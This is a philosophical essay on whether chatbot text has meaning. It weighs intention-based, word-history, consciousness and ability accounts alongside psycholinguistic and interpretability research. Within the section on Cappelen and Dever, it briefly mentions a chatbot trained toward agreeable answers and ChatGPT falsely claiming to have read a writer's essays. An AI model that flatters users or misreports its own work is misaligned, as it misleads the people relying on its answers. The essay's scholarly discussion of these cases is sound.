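Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. In their first example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she has seen the animal. It is in fact a cricket bat, as everybody else can see, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, "bat" meant the animal, even though the other reading was available and would have made her statement true. And if Sita had no idea which kind of bat it was, it would be very odd for her to say the sentence at all.

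They hold that the speaker's intention also determines how to read pronouns and words like "tall". In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take "she" to be Maya. But if Sita is short-sighted and needs her red glasses to recognise anyone far away, "she" could easily be Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the comparison is with people in general. On their view, without an intention there is no fact about what was said.

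Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this affects more than ambiguous sentences, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something must connect a speaker to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it can be about the trunk of a car. Sita's intention settles which variety she is speaking. She still can't use the words to mean just anything. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't intend to talk about a trunk, because she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

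Even a three-year-old who asks for juice can have the necessary attitudes, because they can be implicit, like the intention to borrow a name. They show up in behaviour although the speaker may be unable to state them. Sita has two concepts that correspond to the two words "bat", and her implicit belief about what the words mean consists in that correspondence. Her implicit intention to say that a bat is in the window amounts to her saying so because she thinks one is there. This low standard makes it harder to show that machines fail, because a model would also meet it if an internal state with the right content explained its output.

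### What happens to "bat" inside a model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model can't have implicit intentions, but some rest on technical claims that are wrong or incomplete.

The first concerns tokens. A tokeniser that builds its list from English text is likely to include frequent sequences such as "ee" and "ea" but not "aa", whether or not they mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that information about which units are meaningful is lost before the network processes the text. Nothing labels the meaningful pieces, but the program can normally turn the tokens back into the original text, so they preserve the evidence from which a network could work out the words. Speech has no labels either. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", and the listener has to infer which. The infants who picked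 "bidaku" out of two minutes of unbroken syllables also had to work out where the words were.

Their second claim is that "bat" has the same vector whether it names the animal or the sports equipment, so no state of the model could determine which one its output is about. As with the name "Muhammad", the vector is the same only before the network begins adjusting it to the context. The table simplifies this adjustment to two invented numbers for each word. In each of the last two rows, the network has averaged the starting vector for "bat" with the vector for an earlier word.

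| Vector | Animals | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| "bat" at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "cave" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "cricketer" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "bat" after "cave" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "bat" after "cricketer" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Real vectors are far longer, their numbers rarely have such neat interpretations, and the mixing happens many times. But the principle is the same, and Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that language models distinguish the senses of a word this way.

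Part of the objection still applies to models but not to human speakers. A model's list of tokens has a single entry for "bat", which covers every sense of the word. After "In the shed she found a", some of the probability of "bat" may come from patterns about animals and some from patterns about sport, and the program then picks the word without picking a sense. The words that follow will usually settle which sense it has, whereas Sita had the animal in mind before she spoke.

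People occasionally end up in a similar state. Kaplan describes a speaker who has confused two men called John and stored their names as one. When he says "John", nothing determines which name he is passing on, and Kaplan is inclined to say that "nothing whatsoever is being said", although listeners may still be able to tell whom he means. This conclusion applies only to the confused name, not to the speaker's other words. By the same reasoning, a model's "bat" might mean nothing in a sentence about a shed but mean the animal in a sentence about caves.

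Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that it has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish". This is a fair description of an untrained network, but a network trained on English differs from one trained on proteins, and any knowledge of language would have to lie in that difference. Nerve cells likewise send the same kind of electrical pulse whether they start from the eye or the ear, and no pulse carries a label of its origin.

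They claim that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so that if models intend anything, they intend to predict the next token. This leaves out the stages in which raters or checking programs reward whole answers. It also infers what the trained system does from what the training rewarded. Othello-GPT was rewarded only for predicting moves, yet it learned to keep a record of the board.

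They contrast the process with what happens when someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. She remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and she says so because she wants to answer the question. She could word her answer in several ways, but they would all express the same thing. A model draws its tokens partly at random, so it may give contradictory answers on different occasions.

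A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by this number before it computes the probabilities. In the invented example of the capital of Spain, "Spain" was 450 times as probable as "Portugal" at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as a good setting for language models, it would be about 6,200 times as probable, and near zero the model would almost always draw "Spain". Nobody thinks that an engineer could give a model intentions by lowering the temperature, so randomness can't be the reason it lacks them.

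The remaining claim is that nothing gives a model's internal states any content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that even if tokens matched English words perfectly, the vectors would still be open to infinitely many interpretations. The patterns of firing in Sita's brain are too, for the reasons Quine and Kripke's sceptic gave. The argument assumes that her concept of a bat is already about bats. To exclude models without excluding her, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to explain what gives her concept its content and then show that a model has nothing of the kind.

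### Pretending that a text has a meaning

If chatbots' answers mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with "ersatz meaning", which readers give to a text by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If ants left a trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader would automatically take "bat" to mean either the animal or the sports equipment, but would agree on reflection that the trail itself meant nothing.

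They think the same happens when a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." There is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. Readers take it to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and gives them the best chance of learning something. On this view, a reader who took it to mean a baseball bat would have chosen poorly but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood.

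That last consequence is hard to accept, especially given the comparison with the ants. Someone who pretends that an ant trail is English can learn about windows from it only by luck, but a child who pretends that a chatbot's reply is English can learn that bats fly, even if nothing she already knew would have led her to it. The ordinary English reading of such replies is often true, and the obvious explanation is that the model learned the words from people who used them with that reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this explanation and still refuse to call the result meaning. But then their ersatz meaning would be the same for every competent reader, it would depend on the history of the words, and it could be true or false. Apart from the missing intention, it is hard to see how it would differ from sentence meaning.

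### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice among three claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. What chatbots write is meaningful only if they have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

These three claims can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, text is meaningful only if its producer has certain intentions, and chatbots lack those intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third because they think chatbots do have such intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, citing evidence from human speech.

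Stone and Stojnić give the example of Dr. X, who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6pm. He looks at his watch, which shows four o'clock, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Dr. X intended neither the patient nor the time that his words conveyed. Stone and Stojnić conclude that if meaning had to match intention closely, his instruction would have had no meaning, which neither he nor the nurse would accept. The message about the test at 4pm, which a doctor meant for a child but sent to a nurse, is a similar case.

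Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a reasonable reply to the first case. Dr. X did intend "two hours" to mean two hours and "she" to refer to the person in the room he was pointing at. He was mistaken about his watch and the rooms, but his words still came from intentions.

Slips of the tongue are harder for them to explain. In the standard model of speaking, which starts from a message, each concept the speaker wants to express activates a matching entry in her mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog also activates "bark", "bone" and "cat". The most active entry is selected, which triggers the later stages that arrange the words and then their sounds. If the wrong entry is selected, the speaker says "cat" for "dog", or "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". If the right entries are selected but their sounds change places, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

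Stone and Stojnić imagine a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." In a quiz she would lose the point, even if everyone realised that it was a slip. Her sentence is false, so it must mean something, and "rats" doesn't mean cats here just because she had cats in mind. She intended to say "cats" and didn't, and she said "rats" without intending to, so intending to use a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for using it. Kaplan had made such slips himself, and he gives the example of a speaker who said "Eleanor" but meant "Harriett". He set them aside as "exotic", but even a rare counterexample refutes a claim about what using a word always requires.

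The slip is also a problem for implicit intentions. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, the speaker implicitly intended to say something about cats, since her thought about cats explains why she spoke, but what she said was about rats.

### Words with the right history

In place of intention, Stone and Stojnić propose that an utterance contains a word if the process that produced the utterance selected an entry for that word, and if that entry's history traces back to the word's first use. A speaker who has learned both words spelled "racket" has one entry that goes back through French games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and another that goes back to a Middle English imitation of a noise. Once the process selects the right entry, the conventions of the language supply its meaning. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even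 though the program isn't intentionally following the rules.

This explains the original bat case as well as the appeal to intention does. Sita's sentence was false because she had selected the word for the animal. Cases in which the intention and the selected word agree can't show which of them determines what a sentence says, but when they differ, as in the remark about rats, the selected word does. The proposal also distinguishes the chatbot from the ants, since nothing in an ant selects an English word.

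It does less well with pronouns and with words like "tall". Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to. Their best evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. A rule that matches the object of one clause with the object of the clause before it seems to override the obvious intention. But many sentences allow more than one structure. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Phil in return or that she poked Stanley too. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the structure determines who "him" is, but that leaves open what determines the structure. In a person, it could be the way she put the sentence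 together, but there is much less evidence that anything comparable happens in a model than there is about the senses of words.

Stone and Stojnić warn that critics who call the meaning of chatbots' text an illusion, because no intention lies behind it, will have to say the same of much that people say. The warning is right if every utterance has to match an intention. But a critic could require only that the words come from someone who generally intends to communicate. Dr. X, the quiz contestant and everyone else who speaks would pass that test, even if their words sometimes don't match their intentions. A machine that never had any intentions would fail it.

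The weaker requirement therefore survives the overgeneralisation objection, but it still needs a justification. The contestant's other intentions played no part in making "rats" mean rats. Her remark counts as a *slip* only because she failed to do what she intended, but that is a fact about her performance, not about the word. Stone and Stojnić can explain the meaning of her sentence without mentioning these intentions, so a critic who requires them has to say what they add.

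### Hearing oneself say the wrong word

Another line of research suggests that speakers know less about what they are saying than the quiz example implies. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) had people say one word while hearing their own voice say another. Their 78 Swedish-speaking participants did a Stroop test, in which a person names the colour a word is printed in when the word itself names a colour, often a different one. The mismatch makes it easy to say the wrong word, though these participants did so only about 2 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how often people slip in conversation, where they choose among thousands of words and nobody is testing them.

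The participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked out most other sound. At four points in a list of 250 words, when a participant said "grey" ("grå" in Swedish), the headphones instead played a recording of her saying "green" ("grön") from earlier in the test, or the other way round. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions about whether she had noticed anything.

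When the recording was well timed, which meant a delay of between 5 and 20 thousandths of a second, participants detected 32 per cent of the exchanges. That figure includes people who reported only vague confusion, or who said they had noticed something once the researchers had explained the trick. Across both well-timed and badly timed exchanges, 91 went undetected:

| What the speaker did after an undetected exchange | Cases |
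|---|---|
| Reported the word she had heard | 35 |
| Corrected herself, for example with "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the word she had really said, but later explained that she was correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Gave the word she had really said, with no clear sign of what she believed | 14 |

Lind and colleagues count the first three rows, 85 per cent of the undetected exchanges, as cases in which speakers accepted the inserted word as their own. The first row is the clearest evidence and makes up a little over a third of the total. After ordinary trials, by contrast, participants repeated what they had said 99.4 per cent of the time.

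In a 2015 critique, Meekings and colleagues recalculated the detection rate at 73 per cent by including trials that the original analysis had left out. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that most of those trials came after a participant had already caught one exchange and was listening for more, so they tested vigilance rather than ordinary speech. Only 38 per cent of participants detected the first exchange they met, and half of those exchanges were badly timed. This figure does not depend on the disputed exclusions.

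Two other criticisms concern how far the result extends. People normally hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, which headphones can't imitate, and the Stroop test requires unusual control. Lind and colleagues reply that a more realistic voice would presumably have fooled more people, and that the test makes it *easier* to catch a wrong word, because the right answer has just been on the screen. Neither reply is very convincing without an experiment on ordinary conversation, which they say they hope to run.

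Even if the result extends to conversation, it concerns what speakers believe they have said. A participant who saw grey letters, meant to say "grey" and did say it spoke as she intended. Her later judgement about which word she had said was wrong. Those who protested "I mean grey" were comparing the word they had heard with what they had meant, so they must have had some grasp of what they meant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people partly find out what they have said by listening, but it gives no reason to think that they intended nothing.

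### Dennett's objection to a Central Meaner

Lind and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from the experiment, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued against the idea of a Central Meaner, a place in the mind where somebody decides what to say before the rest of the brain puts it into words. Levelt's model of speaking has a similar component, the Conceptualizer, which produces a finished message. In a passage quoted in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), by Lind, Hall and colleagues, Dennett complains that this makes the Conceptualizer "a homunculus with too much knowledge and responsibility". A homunculus is a little person inside the head. If the message already specifies what to assert and to whom, most of the work of composing the sentence is done before the theory begins,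 and the theory doesn't explain who did it.

In Dennett's alternative, many specialised processes in the brain produce candidate words and phrases at the same time and compete for control, which shifts among them over thousandths of a second. The speaker's general state of mind, which he calls a "mind-set", makes some candidates more likely to win, but no single process could perform a speech act or order one. Often the speaker learns exactly what she is saying only as she says it, which fits the experience of starting a sentence without knowing how it will end. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), Dennett replied to critics who insisted that they knew their own minds better than any theorist could. When one critic asked why he could not insist that he knew what he intended and felt, Dennett answered, "Why not indeed?" He added, "Feel free. Now what?" Dennett wanted an explanation of how such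 intentions arise, and being certain of them doesn't provide one.

The competition model is attractive partly because it addresses a stage that Levelt's model leaves largely unexplained. But the voice experiment supports it only indirectly, because naming the colour on a screen leaves almost no content for competing processes to produce. Lind and colleagues also accept that speakers sometimes plan in detail what to say.

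If Dennett is right, requiring a complete intention before the words would rule out much ordinary human talk. His account would also weaken the argument that models lack meaning because they have no separate stage for settling what to say, since people may not have one either. But explaining how intentions arise doesn't amount to denying that anyone has them. A dinner guest who starts a sentence without knowing how it will end still wants to amuse the table or change the subject, and she will usually stop and start again if the sentence goes somewhere she didn't want. A critic of machine meaning can therefore accept Dennett's account, treat the implicit intention as spread across the competing processes that produce speech, and still ask whether anything in a model plays the role of the guest's wants.

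### The whole hog

*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Cappelen and Dever, describes ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. According to Stone and Stojnić's account of the book, Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT makes assertions and asks questions that reflect what it believes, desires and wonders about. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing such states to them, and that philosophers should be slow to distrust these attributions because they work well. When a theory of intention seems to rule out chatbots, they suspect that its proponents have mistaken peculiarities of humans for requirements on all minds.

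Stone and Stojnić reply that people use such language loosely, as when somebody says that a search engine "found" something. They also object that the whole hog thesis doesn't specify what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT, or which of Grice's three conditions should change. Their own case against such intentions is more careful than the argument from token prediction, because it starts from the rewards that shape current chatbots. These rewards are given for texts, and nothing guarantees that they favour conveying any particular fact. If a user writes, "Is the capital Madrid or Seville? I think it's Seville", a system trained to produce agreeable words might answer, "Yes, it's Madrid." The rewards also reflect what hired raters liked, not what the present user believes, whereas Grice's conditions concern the addressee's mind. And forming an intention normally commits someone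 to a course of action and rules out alternatives, but a chatbot seems only to produce whatever scores well at each point.

These are good reasons for doubt, but they aren't proof. A shop assistant whose manner comes from years of commission and customer ratings can still intend to tell a customer that the shoes run small. The rewards explain how she came to talk as she does, but leave open what she now has in mind. The point about commitment is also weaker for systems that write out a plan and follow it through many steps. Stone and Stojnić argue that the same rewards still guide each step, and that the extra processing makes it harder to attribute intentions because it hides how the system chooses. Moreover, following a plan to repair a program is not the same as intending a reader to learn something by recognising that intention.

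Ordinary conversations won't settle the question, because the same words are compatible with both views. When ChatGPT claimed to have read every word of Amanda Guinzburg's essays, it said what a student who hadn't done the reading might say, and the student certainly has intentions. Better evidence would come from inside the system. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, an implicit intention exists when a thought explains what somebody says. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents the fact to be conveyed, leads to different wordings for different readers, and stops having this effect once the reader shows that she has understood. People could still dispute whether the state really had that content, but finding one would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance in conversation.

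## Understanding, consciousness and borrowed meaning

Even if researchers found a state inside a chatbot that works like an intention to tell a reader about Madrid, many people would still object that the chatbot doesn't understand what it writes. Understanding is the hardest to check of all the things that supposedly give words their meaning, because nobody can observe it directly in anyone else.

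### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no computer understands language just by running a program. His target was software by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this know without being told that he didn't eat the hamburger, and Schank's program could answer such questions too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle objected to "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, but not to "weak AI", the view that such programs usefully simulate thought, as other programs simulate the weather.

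Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English, which tells him which symbols to hand out when he receives certain others. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the batches contain stories and questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument is:

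1. Searle, in the room, carries out every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So carrying out such a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
5. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

A person could in principle run a language model this way too, with pencil and paper. A small model with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, which would take about 32 years at one per second. The delay doesn't affect the logic, but it is a reason to distrust anyone's intuitions about the whole process.

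Researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. The man corresponds to a computer's processor, and nobody thinks a processor understands English. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This reply is less decisive than it seems, because it shows only that Searle himself wouldn't understand. His opponents think a person could carry out a process that understands something the person doesn't. He accuses them of assuming their conclusion, but he does the same when he says the system doesn't understand.

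Another reply was an early version of the overgeneralisation objection. Suppose a program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. According to this reply, denying that the program understands the story would seem to mean denying that she does. Searle imagined a man who opens and closes the valves on a vast set of water pipes, with one pipe connection for each connection between her nerve cells, until the right Chinese answer comes out. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they reproduce only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to cause understanding. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might also have that power, and called this an empirical question. But he didn't say which features of a brain supply it, so his account separates people from computers without explaining the difference.

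The argument also doesn't show that the answers themselves lack meaning. A Chinese reader outside the room learns from them that the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger. If Green's Swahili sentence, which he doesn't understand, can mean that the dog barks, the answers from the room can mean something too.

### How anyone knows that other people understand

People can't observe understanding in one another directly, so they infer it from what others say and do. According to the "other minds reply", which Searle heard at Yale, anyone who does this must in principle also attribute understanding to a computer that passes the same tests.

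Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. For him the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be merely running a program and producing the right output, because the man in the Chinese room does both and doesn't understand.

This turns a question about evidence into a question about what understanding is. That is fair against somebody who thinks understanding simply consists in giving the right answers, just as it would be fair to object if somebody defined infection as fever, which is only evidence of it. The reply doesn't need that definition, though. If good answers are a reason to think a friend understands, the same answers are some reason to think a machine does, unless there is evidence against it. Searle accepts this elsewhere in the paper. He writes that if a robot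 behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He would drop the supposition on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. He says people attribute minds to dogs and apes because of how the animals behave and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours.

The disagreement is about whether finding that a speaker runs a program should cancel the behavioural evidence that it understands. Finding nerve cells in a friend's head doesn't cancel that evidence. Searle thinks programs are different because of the Chinese room argument, so his answer to the other minds reply can't be stronger than that argument.

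Grzankowski and colleagues quote Stevan Harnad's 1992 remark that if a lifelong pen pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine. But chatbots raise a difficulty that Schank's programs didn't, because training shaped their answers to resemble those of people who understand. An examiner likewise gives less credit for a good answer if the candidate may have seen it beforehand. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that new questions are the best safeguard, but point out that nobody knows how new a question has to be. Changing the names in an old puzzle probably isn't enough, and people also do better on the kinds of problem they have met before.

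### Understanding as an experience

On one view, understanding is hard to detect in others because it is a conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as a kind of aboutness grounded in the experiential side of mental life. Phenomenal intentionality theory holds that every other kind of aboutness derives at least partly from this one. An example from the philosopher Galen Strawson makes the idea attractive. A man who speaks only French and a man who speaks only English listen to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different, and the difference seems to be that only one of them understands.

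The Chinese room doesn't support this view by itself, because the man in it is conscious and understands no Chinese. Krzanowski (2025) makes a similar point about machines in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, using a thought experiment in which someone attentively copies hieroglyphs without knowing what any of them mean. Likewise, even a conscious language model wouldn't automatically mean anything by its text. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality can agree, since they think meaning requires the right kind of experience.

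Theories that base meaning on the conscious experience of understanding have more trouble explaining people who speak without that experience. A father can read a bedtime story aloud while planning the next day's shopping and realise at the end of the page that he has taken in nothing, though his daughter has followed every sentence. The words didn't lose their meaning when he stopped paying attention. These theories could appeal to the experiences of the author, or of other people who use the words, but then a chatbot's words would have meaning too, because they also come from people with such experiences.

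A more plausible requirement is that the speaker must be *able* to have such experiences. This excludes every machine that isn't conscious without excluding any ordinary speaker, but nobody can tell which machines are conscious. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that about 3 per cent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience already existed in 2024, 25 per cent that they would by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. If meaning depends on consciousness, then on these estimates some machines will probably meet the requirement by the end of the century. The requirement also means that we can only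 infer that a neighbour understands what she says, though her brain is similar enough to ours to make the inference a good one.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) denies that understanding requires experience, and distinguishes the structure of meaning from a conscious subject's access to it. Goldstein and Levinstein set experience-based theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the relevant experiences. That difficulty is a sensible reason to research other topics, but it isn't evidence against the theories.

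### Understanding as an ability

Teachers usually rely on another idea of understanding, that someone understands if they can cope with a wide range of cases, whatever it feels like. To find out whether a pupil understands fractions, teachers give her new problems, varied enough that she can't solve them from memory.

Searle would object that a program only simulates this ability. He remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view of newer models that write out intermediate steps, test them and revise them. They think that this process can solve many problems without a full understanding of the concepts involved, and that it counts as a form of reasoning, though a brittle one. Addition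 is a better comparison for their case than a storm, because a program that simulates somebody adding 68 and 57 gets 125 and has added the numbers. Searle and the defenders of ability disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or a sum.

On the ability account, strange mistakes are evidence against understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a pupil who does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance in everyone else's. The tutor would start to wonder whether she had memorised the answers. As applied to models, the reasoning is:

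1. A model that has an ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that it has the ability.

People fail in strange ways too. When researchers ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Early and smaller language models made the same mistake. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember confidently that it included "sleep". Grzankowski and colleagues think some of models' false statements may have a similar cause. Other failures come from how a model takes in text. If a model receives "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", it has no direct access to the letters, so miscounting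 the r's is more like bad eyesight than a failure to understand.

A person who falls for the Moses question sees the mistake as soon as somebody points it out. Some models did worse on an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The standard answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving that answer when researchers changed the riddle so that the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. A mistake that persists when the facts are stated plainly is better evidence of a missing ability than one that goes away.

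Van Duijn and colleagues describe other failures of this kind. GPT-4 decoded a simple code 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. People also overlook typing errors in predictable sentences, but the gap is much larger than anyone would expect from a person who understood the code. Models that write out their reasoning do far better, though probability still affects them. Models could also name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. They had no trouble when both facts were in the prompt, so the weakness is in how training stores facts, not in their grasp of the relation. People have a somewhat similar difficulty when they know which letter comes after Q but have to recite the alphabet to find the one before it.

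In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported what they call Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades. A model would correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then fail to use it, in a way that people who can define it wouldn't.

People have façades of understanding too, but they tend to be the reverse of the model's. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Ratings fell much less for things like the plots of films. The participants could use a zip without being able to explain it, whereas the model could explain the rhyme scheme but not use it. If understanding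 means being able to do things, the zip users understand more than the model. But the experiment is also evidence that a speaker's confidence in her own understanding isn't a reliable sign of it.

On the ability account, then, people and models differ in degree and pattern, with no fixed line between them. Grzankowski and colleagues add that someone has to decide which departures from human performance matter. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If belief requires that discomfort, most machines don't believe anything, but neither does a person who takes contradiction calmly. Anyone who adopts this account has to accept that a machine will understand as well as people do once it loses its odd gaps in ability.

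### What researchers find inside models

Two pupils can give the same right answers even if one worked them out and the other copied them. Some philosophers therefore think that understanding requires the right internal organisation. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a language model might contain a model of the world. In the weak sense, researchers need only be able to read the state of the world off the language model's internal numbers. In the strong sense, that information must also form a coherent whole, help produce the output, and carry over to new situations.

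The evidence that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board once looked doubtful, because the program that read the record was complicated enough to have worked out the board itself. A later study removed this doubt by showing that a much simpler program could read the board if it labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Researchers had been looking for the players' colours, but the network was recording the pieces relative to the player whose turn it was.

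Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model made by Anthropic, when it writes rhyming couplets. They used a simplified stand-in for the model to trace which internal features contributed to each word, then checked the results by changing those features in the model itself. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in another rhyme, "habit". When they injected a different word, the model wrote a line that led up to it. So a program that produces one token at a time can still plan for a word several tokens away. The evidence comes from particular prompts and a stand-in that only partly reproduces the model, and planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning what to tell someone.

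Other studies find less order. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But performance fell sharply when the researchers added valid but unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the paths accurately, but the force law implied by their predictions didn't carry over to new problems as Newton's does. In the same year, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism that language models use for arithmetic and found a "bag of heuristics", many small patterns that each cover a narrow range of numbers.

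The training data seem to explain part of the difference. Models that learned Othello from random games had a coherent internal model of the board, while models that learned from championship games didn't, because good players reach only a small share of the positions the rules allow. Text about the world is more like the championship games, since people write about what they find worth mentioning.

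Human knowledge isn't fully coherent either. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California, but the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe showed in 1978 that people tend to place it to the east, because Nevada is mostly east of California. Most people also use heuristics in arithmetic, such as adding 19 by adding 20 and taking away 1. They can usually fall back on a general method such as counting, while the arithmetic study found no sign of one in the models. That is a real difference, but people understand geography without fully coherent knowledge of it, so full coherence can't be necessary for understanding.

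Freire and colleagues raise two doubts about all such findings. Being able to read information off a network doesn't show that the network uses it, and two networks can have similar internal patterns while responding to different properties of their input. Editing experiments like those on the rhymes answer the first doubt. The second is harder to settle because it is the old question of what an internal pattern is *about*, which also arises for brains.

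For communication, the most relevant findings concern how models represent other people's beliefs. In a 2024 study, researchers gave two small models stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The researchers could read off separately where the object was and where the owner thought it was, and changing the record of the owner's belief changed the models' answers. But later work found that irrelevant changes of wording disturb the record of other people's beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that has edited such a record while a model was interacting with someone. Such an experiment would come closest to showing whether a model adjusts what it tells a reader to what the reader believes.

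### Whether all meaning is borrowed

Searle wrote that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use the computer. Philosophers call this derived meaning, which a thing, such as an encyclopedia, has only because someone else gives it. They contrast it with original meaning, which a thing has by itself, as a person's thought about Madrid is supposed to.

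On Searle's view, Luke's text message too has only derived meaning, because it consists of shapes on a screen that owe their meaning to people's thoughts. So if a chatbot's sentence has derived meaning, it is still meaningful and can be true or false like any printed sentence. The remaining dispute is over where that meaning comes from. Krzanowski attributes the apparent meaning to human readers, who project it onto the text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes it to the intentions behind the system's design. The design is the better candidate, because readers can misread the text, which would be hard to explain if they supplied all of its meaning.

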